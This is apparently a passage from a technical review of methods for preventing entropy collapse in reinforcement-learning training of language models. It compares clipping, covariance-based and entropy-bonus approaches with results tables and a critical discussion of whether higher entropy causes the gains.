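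Clipping also depends on numerical precision. Many training programs store log probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that records a value near −10 only to the nearest 1/16. This rounding can change the measured ratio between a token's new and old probabilities by about 6%. Petrenko and colleagues prove that it makes the ratio too high on average, so rare tokens reach the upper limit too early. When they fixed the rounding and trained in a more precise 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy rose in a task where it had collapsed before. They suggest that rounding errors, rather than the algorithms themselves, may have caused some of the entropy collapses reported elsewhere.

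### Acting on selected tokens

Because so few tokens drive the collapse, Cui and colleagues tried to restrain only those. Their Clip-Cov method excludes a random selection of high-covariance tokens from the model's updates. KL-Cov keeps high-covariance tokens in the updates but penalises changes to their probabilities. Both methods affect between one token in 5,000 and one in 500.

The table shows average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems, as percentages. (They are plain averages of the seven scores, and the paper prints slightly different ones.)

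| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 |

The larger model gained much more. Clip-higher also raised the entropy, but its runs became unstable later in training and their scores declined.

Huang and colleagues kept the entropy bonus but applied it only to plausible tokens. Their best version takes the smallest set of tokens that together have 99% of the probability and rewards the model for spreading probability within that set. If a single token has 99%, there is no bonus at that step. The next table compares this method, TRE, with others on the two tasks from their length experiment. "Uncertain tokens only" means training with PPO on only the 20% of tokens where the model's entropy is highest.

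| Method | MATH, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B | MATH, 7B | Countdown, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 57.0 | 64.1 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| PPO with the usual bonus | 56.6 | 63.2 | 73.7 | 72.6 |
| Uncertain tokens only | 57.2 | 62.8 | 73.6 | 72.9 |
| KL-Cov | 58.2 | 66.5 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
| TRE | 58.3 | 67.0 | 74.3 | 75.3 |

TRE's lead over KL-Cov calls for some caution because Huang and colleagues may not have tested KL-Cov at its best. They applied its penalty to 20% of the tokens, at least 100 times the share that Cui and colleagues used.

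A second version of TRE considers only the two most likely tokens and multiplies their entropy by ln 150,000 / ln 2, or about 17. A nominal weight of 0.001 therefore pushes those two tokens towards equal probability with an effective weight of about 0.017. This version beat plain PPO on every task, whereas the usual bonus ruined Countdown performance at a weight of only 0.01. This supports the argument that useless tokens cause much of the harm. Results also got worse when the permitted set of tokens grew. Extending it from 99% to 99.9% of the probability lowered the smaller model's Countdown score from 67.0 to 65.7.

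Shen's method, AEnt, also leaves out unlikely tokens, and adjusts the weight to keep the entropy within a chosen range. It raised the average scores of his two models to 46.8% and 64.4%, which is 1.8 and 2.8 points above GRPO. The adjustment can't explain the gain, because a constant weight gave similar scores. The restriction also looks too mild to explain it. As Shen defines it, AEnt removes only the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary, which leaves about 100,000 tokens and lowers the main term of his own limit by about 3%. He also reports each method at the point in training where its test scores were highest, which inflates all the scores and makes small differences harder to trust.

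### An entropy bonus inside the advantage

Other methods change the advantages instead of adding a term to the objective. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a limited amount of the model's entropy at each token to that token's advantage, which gives extra credit for what the model wrote when it was uncertain. The method treats this entropy as a constant, so the gradient doesn't directly increase it. The paper found that words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", tend to have high entropy, and that the model is more likely to check and correct itself when entropy is high.

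Petrenko and colleagues subtract a multiple of the token's log-probability. Let L(s, a) be log π(a|s) minus its average over all tokens in that state. The gradients of the reward and of the entropy are

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi\bigr] \quad\text{and}\quad -\mathbb{E}\bigl[L\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi\bigr],$$

so adding an entropy bonus with weight τ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(A-\tau L)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi\bigr].$$

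Replacing the advantage A with A − τL is therefore the same as adding the usual bonus. Petrenko and colleagues state this equivalence for REPO-D, one version of their method. REPO-D is more practical than the standard implementation because it needs only the probability of the token the model wrote, which saves memory, and because the weight on the bonus changes during training.

This looks like a rehabilitation of the entropy bonus, but their main experiments test a different version, REPO-R, which uses

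$$A - \zeta\,|A|\,L.$$

The extra factor |A| makes the bonus depend on the reward. Suppose ζ is 0.05 and a token's log-probability is 4 below average. In a successful answer, the bonus raises the token's advantage from 1 to 1.2. In a failed answer, it raises the advantage from −1 to −0.8. If every answer in a group is correct or every answer is wrong, A is 0 and there is no bonus, whereas the usual bonus would keep flattening the policy with no reward to counter it. After each round, the program doubles ζ if entropy is below its starting level and halves it if entropy is above. It can also make ζ negative to reduce entropy.

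The experiments trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, where the model completes everyday tasks by operating simulated apps. Under GRPO, the policy lost nearly 90% of its entropy. REPO-R kept the entropy steady and scored higher than GRPO. ADAPO, which adjusts DAPO's upper clipping threshold automatically, also scored higher than DAPO. The differences were larger on AppWorld than on mathematics, perhaps because the Qwen3 models had already been trained heavily on mathematics problems.

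One test trained the 8-billion-parameter model on one of the two tasks and then on the other. The model first trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly, while the models first trained with DAPO or REPO-R still had plenty of entropy and did better, on average over three runs. Low final entropy may therefore make a model harder to train on the next task, even if it matters little for the current one.

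### Does higher entropy itself cause the gains?

Petrenko and colleagues argue that entropy over the whole of training matters more than its final level. As evidence, they show that models with higher cumulative entropy tend to have higher test accuracy. But their plot compares models saved at different stages of training. Cumulative entropy grows with every step and accuracy usually grows too, so the two would be somewhat correlated even if entropy had no effect on accuracy.

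Their best result came from RLOO without any entropy control. This algorithm uses each batch of answers for a single update and then samples new ones. With the larger model, it completed 79% of the normal AppWorld test tasks and 71% of the harder ones, a record at the time. RLOO could have succeeded because it keeps more entropy than GRPO, or because it avoids learning from answers generated by an older version of the model.

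Cui and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they tried several ways of keeping entropy up. The usual entropy bonus and the KL penalty both kept it steady but didn't improve the score. KL-Cov did improve the score, and late in training it kept entropy over ten times as high as in plain GRPO. When they varied the settings of their own methods to produce different levels of entropy, they saw no relationship between entropy and score.

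Huang and colleagues found something similar when they rewarded the model for giving less probability to its most likely token. This discourages overconfidence as directly as TRE does, but it scored below plain PPO on all three of their tasks, including one that rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

The source of the entropy therefore seems to matter more than the amount. Some entropy is necessary, because a model that always writes the same answer gives training nothing to compare. The methods with the clearest gains protect alternatives that are already plausible or have just earned a reward, and the usual bonus does neither. All of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. The gains from Clip-Cov and KL-Cov grew with model size, while TRE's gain on MATH shrank, so it is hard to predict how well any of these methods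 would work on a much larger model.
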